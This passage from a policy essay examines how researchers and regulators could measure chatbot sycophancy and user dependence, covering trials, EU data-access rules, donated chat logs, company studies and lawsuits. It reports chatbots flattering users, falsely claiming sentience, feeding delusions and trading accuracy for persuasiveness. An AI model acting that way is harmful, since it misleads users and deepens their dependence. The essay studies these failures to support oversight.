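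Heavier users also had less contact with other people. Participants chose how long to talk, so this finding and the link between heavy use and loneliness are only correlations. Average loneliness fell slightly during the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain the drop. The first measurement of dependence came after a week of use, when some attachment might already have formed. The heaviest user averaged only about 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

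### Flattering advice and political persuasion

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments in which about 1,600 participants considered conflicts with others and received either sycophantic or more balanced advice. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic advice were less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated the answers higher, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason these participants were less willing to repair the conflict.

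In Milli's study, asking users what they wanted revealed a problem with political tweets that engagement data had not shown. In Cheng's study, participants rated the sycophantic version higher and said they were more likely to return to it. The harm appeared only when the researchers also asked about the participant's relationship with someone else. Those answers were still only stated intentions, and participants might have made up with the other person later anyway.

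Experiments on persuasion are much larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts up to 27%. These are relative gains, so a model that had moved opinions by 10 points would move them by about 15 after the most effective training. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The training and prompts that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. These results give auditors a reason to examine how a company trained and prompted its model before examining how much information the model has about each user.

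*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI out-persuaded the experts. Comparisons with humans help regulators distinguish persuasion that any good speaker can manage from an ability that no person has.

### What is easier and harder with chats

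Experiments on feeds can miss spillovers between users. If researchers clean up one person's feed, her friends still see hostile posts, argue about them and share them with her. Suppose a cleaner feed warms her feelings toward the other party by one degree, and each of 40 friends whose feeds are also clean adds 0.05 degrees (again, invented numbers). Cleaning everyone's feed would warm her feelings by three degrees, but an experiment on scattered individuals would detect only one degree of warming.

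One person's private chats mostly don't affect other people, because they don't appear in anyone else's conversations. But if advice from a chatbot ends a friendship, the friend is affected too. Users' ratings may also go into training, so a group that rates flattery highly could eventually change the model for everyone.

Outsiders can also build a rival version of a chatbot more easily than a rival feed, because a feed needs a supply of posts. Through a developer interface, they can use system prompts to instruct the same model to be candid with some people and warm with others, assigning people at random. They could also pay ChatGPT users to add an instruction requesting criticism, much as Gauthier and colleagues paid people to change a setting. A browser extension could rewrite answers before users saw them, but the original answers would stay in the conversation history, so ChatGPT might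 refer to something the user never read.

None of these methods can test the production model with a reward signal removed, because outsiders can't retrain it. Hackenburg and colleagues could train some models with downloadable weights for persuasion, but such models are at best stand-ins for ChatGPT. Outsiders can instruct ChatGPT to be candid, but that may not have the same effect as training a model to be candid from the start.

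Sample size is another obstacle. To detect an average difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a trial needs about 15.7/*d*² people per version. That is about 1,600 people for a difference of 0.1, which a university could afford to recruit. Detecting rare harms takes many more. If a version doubled the share of users with heightened emotional attachment from 0.15% to 0.30%, a trial would need about 15,700 people per version to detect the change. OpenAI could easily include that many users in an A/B test, but outsiders can't see the results.

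### Consent to a harmful version

Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded sources rather than increasing it, to avoid giving anyone a feed they thought might be more harmful. This precaution is sensible, but it makes an experiment less informative if the effects of X's algorithm are as persistent as Gauthier and colleagues suspect. Taking something away from people who have used it for years may have little measurable effect, even if giving it to new users would harm them.

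Piccardi and colleagues increased consenting participants' exposure to hostile posts by about 11 a day for a week. That seems defensible for adults who already saw many such posts. Assigning a lonely teenager to a chatbot built to encourage attachment would be much harder to justify, even with consent. Excluding minors and people in crisis protects them, but it also leaves out the people for whom the results matter most.

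Asking for consent can also bias the result, because people who know that their chatbot may be flattering them will probably discount its praise. Piccardi and colleagues told participants only the essentials about the study's purpose. Researchers running a chatbot trial could likewise tell participants only that the versions differ in style, then explain the details afterwards and offer help to anyone who needs it.

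In many cases, the safest design compares the existing product with a more candid version, so that no user receives anything worse than they would have used anyway. Researchers should still decide in advance which warning signs would make them stop the experiment. Companies' ordinary A/B tests deserve the same precautions, since users may not know they are in one.

### Should companies disclose their A/B tests?

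Platforms don't register major changes to their algorithms in advance, as researchers do with their experiments. Bagchi and colleagues argue that companies should consistently disclose such changes, partly because a company could otherwise improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it. A stronger rule would also require companies to disclose the A/B tests they use to choose which version to release.

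Disclosing these tests would be of considerable benefit, because they use the real product, real users and random assignment. The tests would also give outsiders evidence of what a company optimizes for, for example if it measures return visits in every test and loneliness in none. In April 2025, disclosure would have shown that users returned more often to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew for sycophancy.

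Companies would reasonably object that publishing results would reveal trade secrets and unreleased features, and that they run so many tests that the important ones would be hard to find if all were published. A rule could cover only tests of versions the company releases, and require it to give full results to the regulator and a summary to the public.

A company that must publish whatever it measures has a reason not to measure harm, and this problem is harder to solve. Piccardi's experiment shows how much a test limited to engagement can miss. The rule would therefore have to specify some of the measurements, such as a sycophancy score and a short survey of a sample of users about sleep and social contact. It should also require separate results for minors.

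Publishing many outcomes also creates false alarms. If a company compares two identical versions on 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one difference looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Critics could seize on that difference, or the company could advertise it if it looked like an improvement. Registering the main outcomes before the test starts would limit both problems.

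Even with these rules, most A/B tests are probably too short to show dependence. A company could keep a small, randomly chosen group on the older version for several months after a release. This would be inconvenient, and wrong if the older version had a known safety flaw, but otherwise it would provide evidence that outsiders can't produce on their own. Requiring disclosure only for released versions, with a set of outcomes that must be reported, seems worth the burden.

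### A trial of ChatGPT

Random assignment works the same way for chatbots as for feeds, and paying people to change a setting needs little adjustment. A useful trial could ask a random half of its participants to use an instruction that makes ChatGPT more candid, or to turn off memory. With about 4,200 volunteers, the trial could detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations even if a quarter of them dropped out.

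The trial would need to run for at least six months and measure friendships, sleep and decisions as well as satisfaction. It should include some people who have hardly used a chatbot before, because established users may already have formed lasting habits. To learn whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would also have to randomize how much time people spend with the chatbot, for example by paying some heavy users to limit themselves to ten minutes a day. If OpenAI changed the model midway, both groups would get the new one, so the comparison would remain fair, but the result would apply to a mixture of versions.

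Even a successful trial wouldn't show what OpenAI optimizes ChatGPT for. It could show that ChatGPT makes some people more dependent even if OpenAI had never rewarded dependence, and OpenAI would still have to reduce that risk.

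## Researchers' access to records of real use

A trial can show how ChatGPT affects volunteers, but researchers need records of real use to find out how often harmful conversations happen outside a trial. Companies hold almost all of these records. Researchers who study feeds have fought for access to such records for years.

### How researchers lost access to feed data

The companies' best argument for refusing researchers access comes from the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In the 2010s, an academic's personality quiz on Facebook collected data about some 270,000 people who installed it and about their friends, who had not agreed to take part. The quiz may have exposed 87 million people in all, more than 300 for each person who installed it. The data ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

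Facebook later made the same privacy argument against a much more careful project, New York University's Ad Observatory. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw on Facebook and Facebook's stated reasons for showing each ad. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and it cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The researchers answered that those people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Within days, a Commission official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

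Companies also closed tools they had once offered. Twitter withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and a year later Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow how public posts spread, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Twitter's top paid tier cost about $42,000 a month. Selling access weakens the privacy argument considerably, because a post is just as sensitive when somebody pays for it. In a September 2026 keynote, summarized by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the information scientist Katrin Weller similarly said that the platforms had called researchers negligent with sensitive data while regularly selling the same data to customers.

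In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of scraping posts in breach of X's terms and of costing it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. The prospect of another lawsuit can deter a small research group even if it wins the first.

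The DSA gave researchers their own legal claim to platform data, but that claim is of limited use for studying an election if a company can delay access until after the vote. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, sought public posts from X to study the German election of February 23, 2025. A Berlin court ordered X to provide access in early February, but X contested the order, and the election took place before the dispute was resolved.

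The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for breaching this duty. It found that X's terms forbade eligible researchers from scraping public data and that its application process put needless obstacles in their way. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). That period ends in January 2027, when ChatGPT's duties begin.

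### The two routes in Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA contains separate rules for public and non-public data.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whatever is publicly accessible in the service's interface | Non-public data the company holds |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers affiliated with a research organization |
| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the country where the service is established |

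Researchers could not use the second route until October 2025, after the Commission adopted detailed rules in a delegated act. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions that applicants must meet, including independence from commercial interests, adequate data security and a promise to publish the results free of charge. Applicants must also show that their research concerns systemic risk in the EU and that it needs the data requested.

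If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", a legal demand for specific data. The company can ask the regulator to amend the request on the grounds that it lacks the data, or that providing them may create a serious security weakness or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative. Mediation may follow, and a company that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing may have to go to the Irish courts quickly, according to the law firm Matheson.

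Security and trade secrets are reasonable grounds for withholding some records, such as a spam filter's settings or a valuable ranking model. But neither justifies refusing all access, and under Article 40(4) a regulator, rather than the company, judges these arguments.

### Requests so far

X has rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications for public data, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. Bekavac and Mayer note that some platforms refuse applications because the proposed research doesn't exclusively concern systemic risks in the EU. Almost any study of a global platform would fail that test if companies applied it strictly.

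Few researchers have made much progress with non-public data. Regulators had received 49 applications for access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and the risks applicants wanted to study included AI features.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first refusals. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and were refused on February 19 because the application failed five of the seven conditions. The team could not prove that its members worked at universities because the documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. It also did not adequately justify the data and time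 frames it requested.

Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They wrote the application like a grant proposal, but it was a legal filing that needed their universities' lawyers, security staff and data protection officers. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, so later applicants should do better. But the application process will still favor large universities. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win funding and need funding to complete the application for data.

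In the same week, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, applied for data on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says the group asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary. If most stop, news sites lose the visits that pay for their reporting. AlgorithmWatch had filed an earlier request in February 2024, about chatbots before the European elections, and then waited 20 months for the rules to take effect.

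Accounts differ on whether regulators have approved any application for vetted access under Article 40(4). Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access, but Weller said in the keynote less than two weeks later that regulators had approved no applications. Weller's account seems more reliable because her institute, GESIS, advises applicants, but she could have missed an approval.

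Meanwhile, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined from outside Google when the summaries appear, how good their sources are and whether those sources support the claims. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that in December Google began to show website owners how many clicks they receive from AI Overviews. Publishers could pool these figures without asking a regulator, but they still would not know how many clicks they would have received if Google had shown no summary, and AlgorithmWatch's argument depends on that number.

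### What counts as "data"?

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Companies have used this gap to argue for a narrow definition, according to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026). Booking.com and Amazon wanted the term to cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to handing over raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create data they don't already have.

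A recital in the delegated act supports a much wider meaning, with examples that include engagement histories, the results of A/B tests, records of changes to moderation and internal documents. Companies must also publish catalogs of what researchers can request, and these vary a lot. Zalando's included A/B tests, but Meta and Google mostly linked to existing tools. Researchers at a workshop described in DSA Observatory's *Workshop Report* complained that they could hardly request records they didn't know existed. They proposed starting with exploratory requests and using the answers to write better ones.

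Meta's objection would matter a great deal for chatbots. OpenAI stores conversations, but no count of the sycophantic ones exists until somebody defines sycophancy and runs a classifier over the chats. If "data" means only existing tables, OpenAI could refuse to count. Requests do need some limit, since a company can't build a new measurement system for every doctoral student. But OpenAI has already built classifiers for emotional reliance and signs of psychosis, and running one of them on another month of chats is a modest demand.

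### Why a chat is harder to share than a post

Article 40(12) of the DSA gives researchers little access to chatbot use because almost nothing in chatbots is public. In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch and its partners asked several platforms for a daily list of the most viral posts in each EU country (*Reality check and a special present*, 2025). Researchers couldn't request an equivalent list for a chatbot. On ChatGPT, they could collect custom GPTs, chats that users have published by link and, from 2027, the public ad archive that the DSA requires, but these wouldn't be a fair sample of private conversations.

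Removing names from private chats doesn't make them anonymous. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters from the New York Times soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, from her searches. Chats contain far more detail. Suppose a user mentions living in a town of 20,000 adults, working as a nurse, having twins and getting divorced. If 1 in 50 adults there is a nurse, 1 in 40 has twins and 1 in 20 is getting divorced, and these facts are independent, the expected number of adults who fit all three by chance is only 0.5. The user is probably the only one, and anyone who knows her will recognize her.

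Search data is often protected by releasing a query only if enough people have typed it. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share search data with competitors, and the Commission wants chatbot makers to be included. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* describes a shift from that frequency rule to limits based on a query's length and the names in it. Google called the privacy protections "dangerously ineffective", according to MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU 'overreach'*. Google has a commercial reason to object, but the technical problem is real, and it is worse for chats. A frequency rule would release a search like "weather Berlin" but hardly any 60-word messages, because people rarely write the same one.

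Communications law may be another barrier. EU rules protect the confidentiality of messages between people, but it is unsettled whether they cover a chat with software. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when certain providers may disclose the contents of users' communications, and it is also unclear how it applies to chatbots. EU data protection law applies either way, with stricter rules for information about health, religion or sexuality. People tell chatbots about all three, and often discuss relatives who have not consented.

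### Transcripts that users provide

Researchers can get records from users instead of from the company. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT's models through their own website to users who agreed to have their chats collected and released. They gathered about a million conversations from some 200,000 users. Other researchers can download the dataset and check any finding based on it, which they cannot do with any company study.

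WildChat averages about 2.5 exchanges per conversation and five conversations per user, so it shows little of the long relationships that cause most concern. The site where the conversations were collected also had no equivalent of ChatGPT's memory, and people who find a free tool on a site for developers are not typical users. Privacy was a problem even though all the users had consented. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found identifying information in 48% of the translation requests it examined, because people paste in letters and emails written by others.

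Another sample comes from conversations that users shared through public links. In November 2025, the Washington Post analyzed 47,000 such ChatGPT conversations preserved by the Internet Archive. ChatGPT began its answers with some form of "yes" almost ten times as often as with some form of "no". This hints at a tendency to agree with users, but "yes" is the right answer to many questions, and people share chats that impressed them.

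Data donation, in which users give researchers a copy of their own records, can capture much longer histories. ChatGPT lets people export all their chats, and EU law gives them a right to their data. But a random sample of donors would include few people in trouble. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment. At that rate, 5,000 donors would include seven or eight such people in a given week, or about four if those people were half as likely as others to donate.

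Recruiting people who have already been harmed solves that problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations.

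No puppet test has produced histories like these. But the 19 people were chosen because something went wrong, so their histories can't show how often that happens, or whether the chatbot caused the delusions or went along with them. Comparing these people with equally heavy users who had no such trouble would help. If those users' chatbots claimed to be sentient just as often, the claims alone would be a poor explanation for the delusions.

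Researchers can also use donated logs to check a company's safeguards. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent three weeks in 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical breakthrough, shared his transcript with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Adler ran classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published months earlier. In a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages from the transcript, more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks. OpenAI therefore had a tool that could have flagged the conversation, though Adler's analysis can't show whether OpenAI was using it.

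### Studies by the companies themselves

Only the companies can sample from all their users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, automatically classified messages from more than a million conversations, so that no researcher read them. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%.

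The percentage is small, but 1.9% of 18 billion messages a week is 342 million. The figure is a share of messages, so it doesn't show how many people have such conversations or how intense they are. The study excluded users who said they were under 18 and people who had opted out of having their chats used for training. It classified what people wanted from ChatGPT but didn't measure how much ChatGPT flattered them. Outsiders can check part of the method, because the team compared its classifiers with human judgments on the public WildChat dataset, but they can't check the results.

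Anthropic uses a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024. Claude records the topic and other features of each conversation. Software groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a description of each group that leaves out private details. Clio discards groups with too few users. Staff can then see, without opening anyone's chat, that many people ask about visa applications, for example. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. The method works better for common topics than for rare harms, because the minimum group size removes the rarest cases.

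*Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, comes closest to what a regulator would want. It examines 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment", meaning that a chatbot may distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. The last column of the table applies each rate to the whole sample.

| Severe potential for | Rate | Conversations in the sample |
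|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | about 1,150 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | about 710 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 250 |

Milder forms were much more common, occurring in roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. In a separate set of chats that users had rated, the more disempowering ones received above-average ratings, and their share grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Ratings were below average when there were signs that people had acted on the advice and regretted it. These findings from real users support the result of Cheng's experiment on sycophantic advice, which used paid participants.

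These rates come from a Claude model's judgment of Claude's conversations, and as with OpenAI's estimates of distress, false alarms could easily outnumber real cases. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's labels with human ones, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the work on the same chats. They also measured only the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what people did after closing the app. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing unflattering numbers, but it chose the week, the definitions and whether to publish, and a company in that position could withhold results it disliked.

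### Twenty million chats for a lawsuit

A court has already forced OpenAI to hand over more conversations than any researcher has received. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, sought the conversations to check whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to provide 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

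OpenAI itself had proposed the sample of 20 million chats when the publishers asked for 120 million. It later offered to search the sample and hand over only chats that involved the publishers' work, arguing that nearly all the others were irrelevant and private. The judges found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting who could see the chats gave enough protection to users, who had no say in the decision.

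The order sets an awkward precedent for privacy, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that outsiders can never examine chats safely. It doesn't directly help researchers, because the publishers' lawyers and experts may use the chats only for the lawsuit.

Even if researchers had this sample, they could learn little from it about dependence. Suppose OpenAI had drawn the sample's 20 million conversations from 20 billion stored ones, or 1 in every 1,000. Someone with 500 conversations would probably not appear in the sample at all, and would rarely appear more than once. To see whether a person gradually withdraws from friends, researchers need a sample of users' whole histories, which also makes people easiest to identify.

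### Safer ways to examine chats

The regulator that approves an Article 40(4) request also decides how the researcher gets access, under rules set by the European Commission. Three ways of giving access to chats are plausible.

| Design | What researchers see | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Transcripts without names, on machines they can't copy from | A second vetted team, or the regulator, using the same records |
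| Query run by the company | The output of their own code or classifier | The regulator, and partly outsiders with planted chats |
| Aggregate statistics | Totals that the company has prepared | An auditor with access to the records |

A secure room is best for finding harms that nobody has defined yet. A psychiatrist who reads 300 whole histories may notice a pattern that no classifier was built to find. But the psychiatrist also sees people's secrets and may recognize someone, so this design suits small samples, preferably of users who have agreed. An independent body, rather than the company, could run the room. The British taskforce report led by Boutopoulou recommends a statutory intermediary of this kind for social media data, alongside scraping and data donation.

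When the company runs the query, researchers never see a chat, and the sample can include every user. But they have to trust the company to run their code on the right records. They could test this with planted chats. Suppose testers create 400 flattering chats in ordinary accounts, and the company gives the regulator its labels for all the chats in the study before learning which accounts are the testers'. If it labeled only 300 of the 400 as flattering, either the classifier misses about a quarter of such cases or the company left some records out, and the regulator would know to ask for an explanation.

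Aggregate statistics protect users best, and researchers can do the least with them. The company can add random noise so that nobody can tell from a total whether a particular person is in it. With one common method,

typical size of the noise (standard deviation) = 1.41 × *k* / *ε*

where *k* is the most that one person can add to the total and *ε* is a privacy setting, with lower values giving stronger protection. If *ε* is 0.5 and each person counts once, the noise is about 2.8. That hardly affects a total of 1,150 but makes a total of 4 meaningless. If the company counts conversations and one person can contribute 100 of them, the noise rises to about 280. Counting affected users is therefore better than counting conversations, and it is also closer to what a regulator needs to know.

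Adding noise to a dataset doesn't prevent errors in it. Facebook gave researchers a large aggregate dataset on shared links, and in 2021 it admitted that the figures had left out about half of its American users. A researcher in Italy noticed because the numbers didn't match another report that Facebook had published. Companies should publish overlapping statistics wherever they can, because researchers may then catch errors by comparing them.

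### What to request from OpenAI

The best early requests under Article 40(4) may be for company records rather than chats. Researchers could ask for the A/B tests behind each released version of ChatGPT, the dates of changes to the system prompt and the results of internal sycophancy tests. The delegated act's examples already include test results and internal documents, so these requests need no new law. Because the records describe the company's actions and reveal nothing about any one user, OpenAI's main objection would be that they contain trade secrets. The regulator could address this by restricting publication of the details.

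The Irish regulator will decide on requests to OpenAI. It was already responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). If a team applies in early January 2027 and the regulator takes 80 working days, as it did with Goanta and Iamnitchi, it will decide around the end of April, not counting time for any objection or mediation. OpenAI may have released and retired several versions of ChatGPT by then. A request should therefore cover future versions as well, or ask OpenAI to preserve the records of each one.

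Requests about private conversations need a different form from requests about posts. Researchers should first ask for a query to be run on a random sample of users, with the results broken down by age and by version of the assistant. They should then ask to read, in a secure room, the conversations of a smaller number of users who consent. OpenAI could respond that the designation covers only search, and a regulator may well have to settle the question when the first such request is made.

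Even complete records would leave out chats users had deleted and everything that happened outside the app. Researchers have no right under Article 40 to records from Claude or Character.AI, because neither is a designated service.

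## Internal documents from whistleblowers, courts and regulators

Courts and investigators can demand records from any company within their jurisdiction, whether or not it runs a designated service, and employees sometimes leak them. These documents can show things that outside tests can't, such as which metric the company based a launch decision on, who objected and what the company already knew. Most of the public documents concern Facebook and Instagram. Much less is public about chatbots, and a good deal of that consists of accusations.

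### The Haugen papers

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021, copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion and gave them to Congress, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Wall Street Journal. According to Solarova and colleagues, the documents show that the company put engagement ahead of users' well-being and promoted inflammatory posts. The documents include the figures behind that summary.

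In 2018, Facebook reorganized its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", saying it wanted to strengthen ties between friends. The Journal reported that the company's internal point system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment. A post with 100 likes scored 100 points, while a post with 20 likes, 10 angry faces and four long comments scored 190. Facebook's own data scientists warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because the new system rewarded it.

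Facebook's system favored posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains. Staff also tested removing this preference when ranking posts about civic and health topics, which reduced false content. According to an employee's notes from April 2020, Mark Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change if it materially reduced the interactions metric. These notes are very direct evidence of what Facebook was optimizing for. Someone who had recorded millions of feeds could have seen what Facebook promoted, but not that a drop in that metric was enough to block a fix.

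The papers also help establish what the company knew and when. The Washington Post reported that from 2017 Facebook gave the angry face five times the weight of a like. By 2019, its data scientists had confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation. Facebook lowered the weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

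Other papers are easier to misread. According to a 2019 Instagram slide, the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had these issues, and that for 11 other problems, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. That is a fair correction. The girls were also giving their own impressions of what caused their feelings, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Zuckerberg accused the press of using leaked documents selectively, and readers couldn't fully check this because Haugen chose what to copy.

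### The lawsuits against Meta

In an American lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents before trial, so the selection doesn't depend on what one employee managed to copy. People and school districts suing Meta and other platforms quote many such documents in a brief that became public in November 2025.

According to the brief, Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 that the company make all teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, which would have made it harder for adult strangers to contact them. The growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. Meta applied the setting to new accounts of younger teenagers in 2021 and to teenagers generally in 2024.

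The brief also describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. The plaintiffs call this concealment, while Meta says the study was flawed because participants' expectations influenced their answers. Meta's objection is reasonable, since participants knew they had stopped using Facebook. But Meta could have published the results with that caveat, and outside researchers could then have tried to improve the design. More generally, Meta says the plaintiffs rely on "cherry-picked quotes".

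In one of the state cases, New Mexico accused Meta of knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. In March 2026, a jury found thousands of violations and set a penalty of $375 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

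The largest case ended without a verdict. In August 2026, a federal trial began in Oakland over claims that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively and had misled families about the risks. Meta settled with the states in the second week, before Zuckerberg testified. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

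According to Meta (2026), the company may pay about $18 billion over ten years, though roughly 30% of that depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and paying matching amounts. The size of the sum is weak evidence that the claims were true. A company that sees a 20% chance of losing $100 billion faces an expected loss of $20 billion, so it could rationally pay $18 billion even if it expects to win.

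Under Meta's settlement, teenagers will get a default limit of two hours a day, a nighttime block and the option of a feed that Meta's recommender doesn't personalize. The terms were subject to court approval when the parties announced them. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will have broad access to information and can take concerns to the states. Meta will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation.

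None of the announced terms specifies what Meta's main ranking system may optimize for. Katharina Kopp of the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy objects in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta will still earn its money by holding young people's attention. The daily limit caps this, but within it Meta has the same reason as before to make the feed hard to leave. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, so more internal documents may become public.

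### What the FTC asked chatbot makers

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines a companion broadly enough to cover any chatbot that can simulate human conversation, for example by giving emotional support or professional advice.

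The FTC asked for almost everything an auditor would need to work out what a company optimizes its chatbot for.

| What the companies had to provide | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Any connection they have drawn between revenue and measures of use | Whether longer chats are worth more money |
| Plans to make chats longer or more frequent | Whether more use was a goal or a side effect |
| For each version, the main metrics and thresholds in its assessment for release, and the job title of whoever approved it | What result could have stopped the launch |
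| Safeguards they considered and rejected, with the reasons | What they were unwilling to give up |
| Documents about concerns that staff raised | What the company knew, and when |
| Research, including A/B tests, on harm or on time spent | Whether it measured harm as carefully as use |

The FTC also wanted monthly figures on the minutes people spend each day at the median, 75th and 95th percentiles, broken down by age group. These are much more informative than an average. If 90% of users spend 10 minutes a day with a chatbot and 10% spend three hours, the average is 27 minutes, which matches neither group, while the 95th percentile is 180 minutes.

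An official at each company has to swear to the answers, which cover the period since January 2022. But the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so the public may never learn which company gave which answer. Such studies are also slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

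The FTC's demands of October 2026 are closer to a prosecution, since they are part of an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive conduct and the FTC could use the documents in a lawsuit. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make executives testify, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". The published descriptions don't mention flattery or dependence.

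In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including user retention, sycophancy and the treatment of minors, according to Ha's *OpenAI faces investigation from state attorneys general*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) attributes the demand to 42 states. As the article notes, a subpoena is a request for documents, not a finding of wrongdoing.

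### Lawsuits against OpenAI

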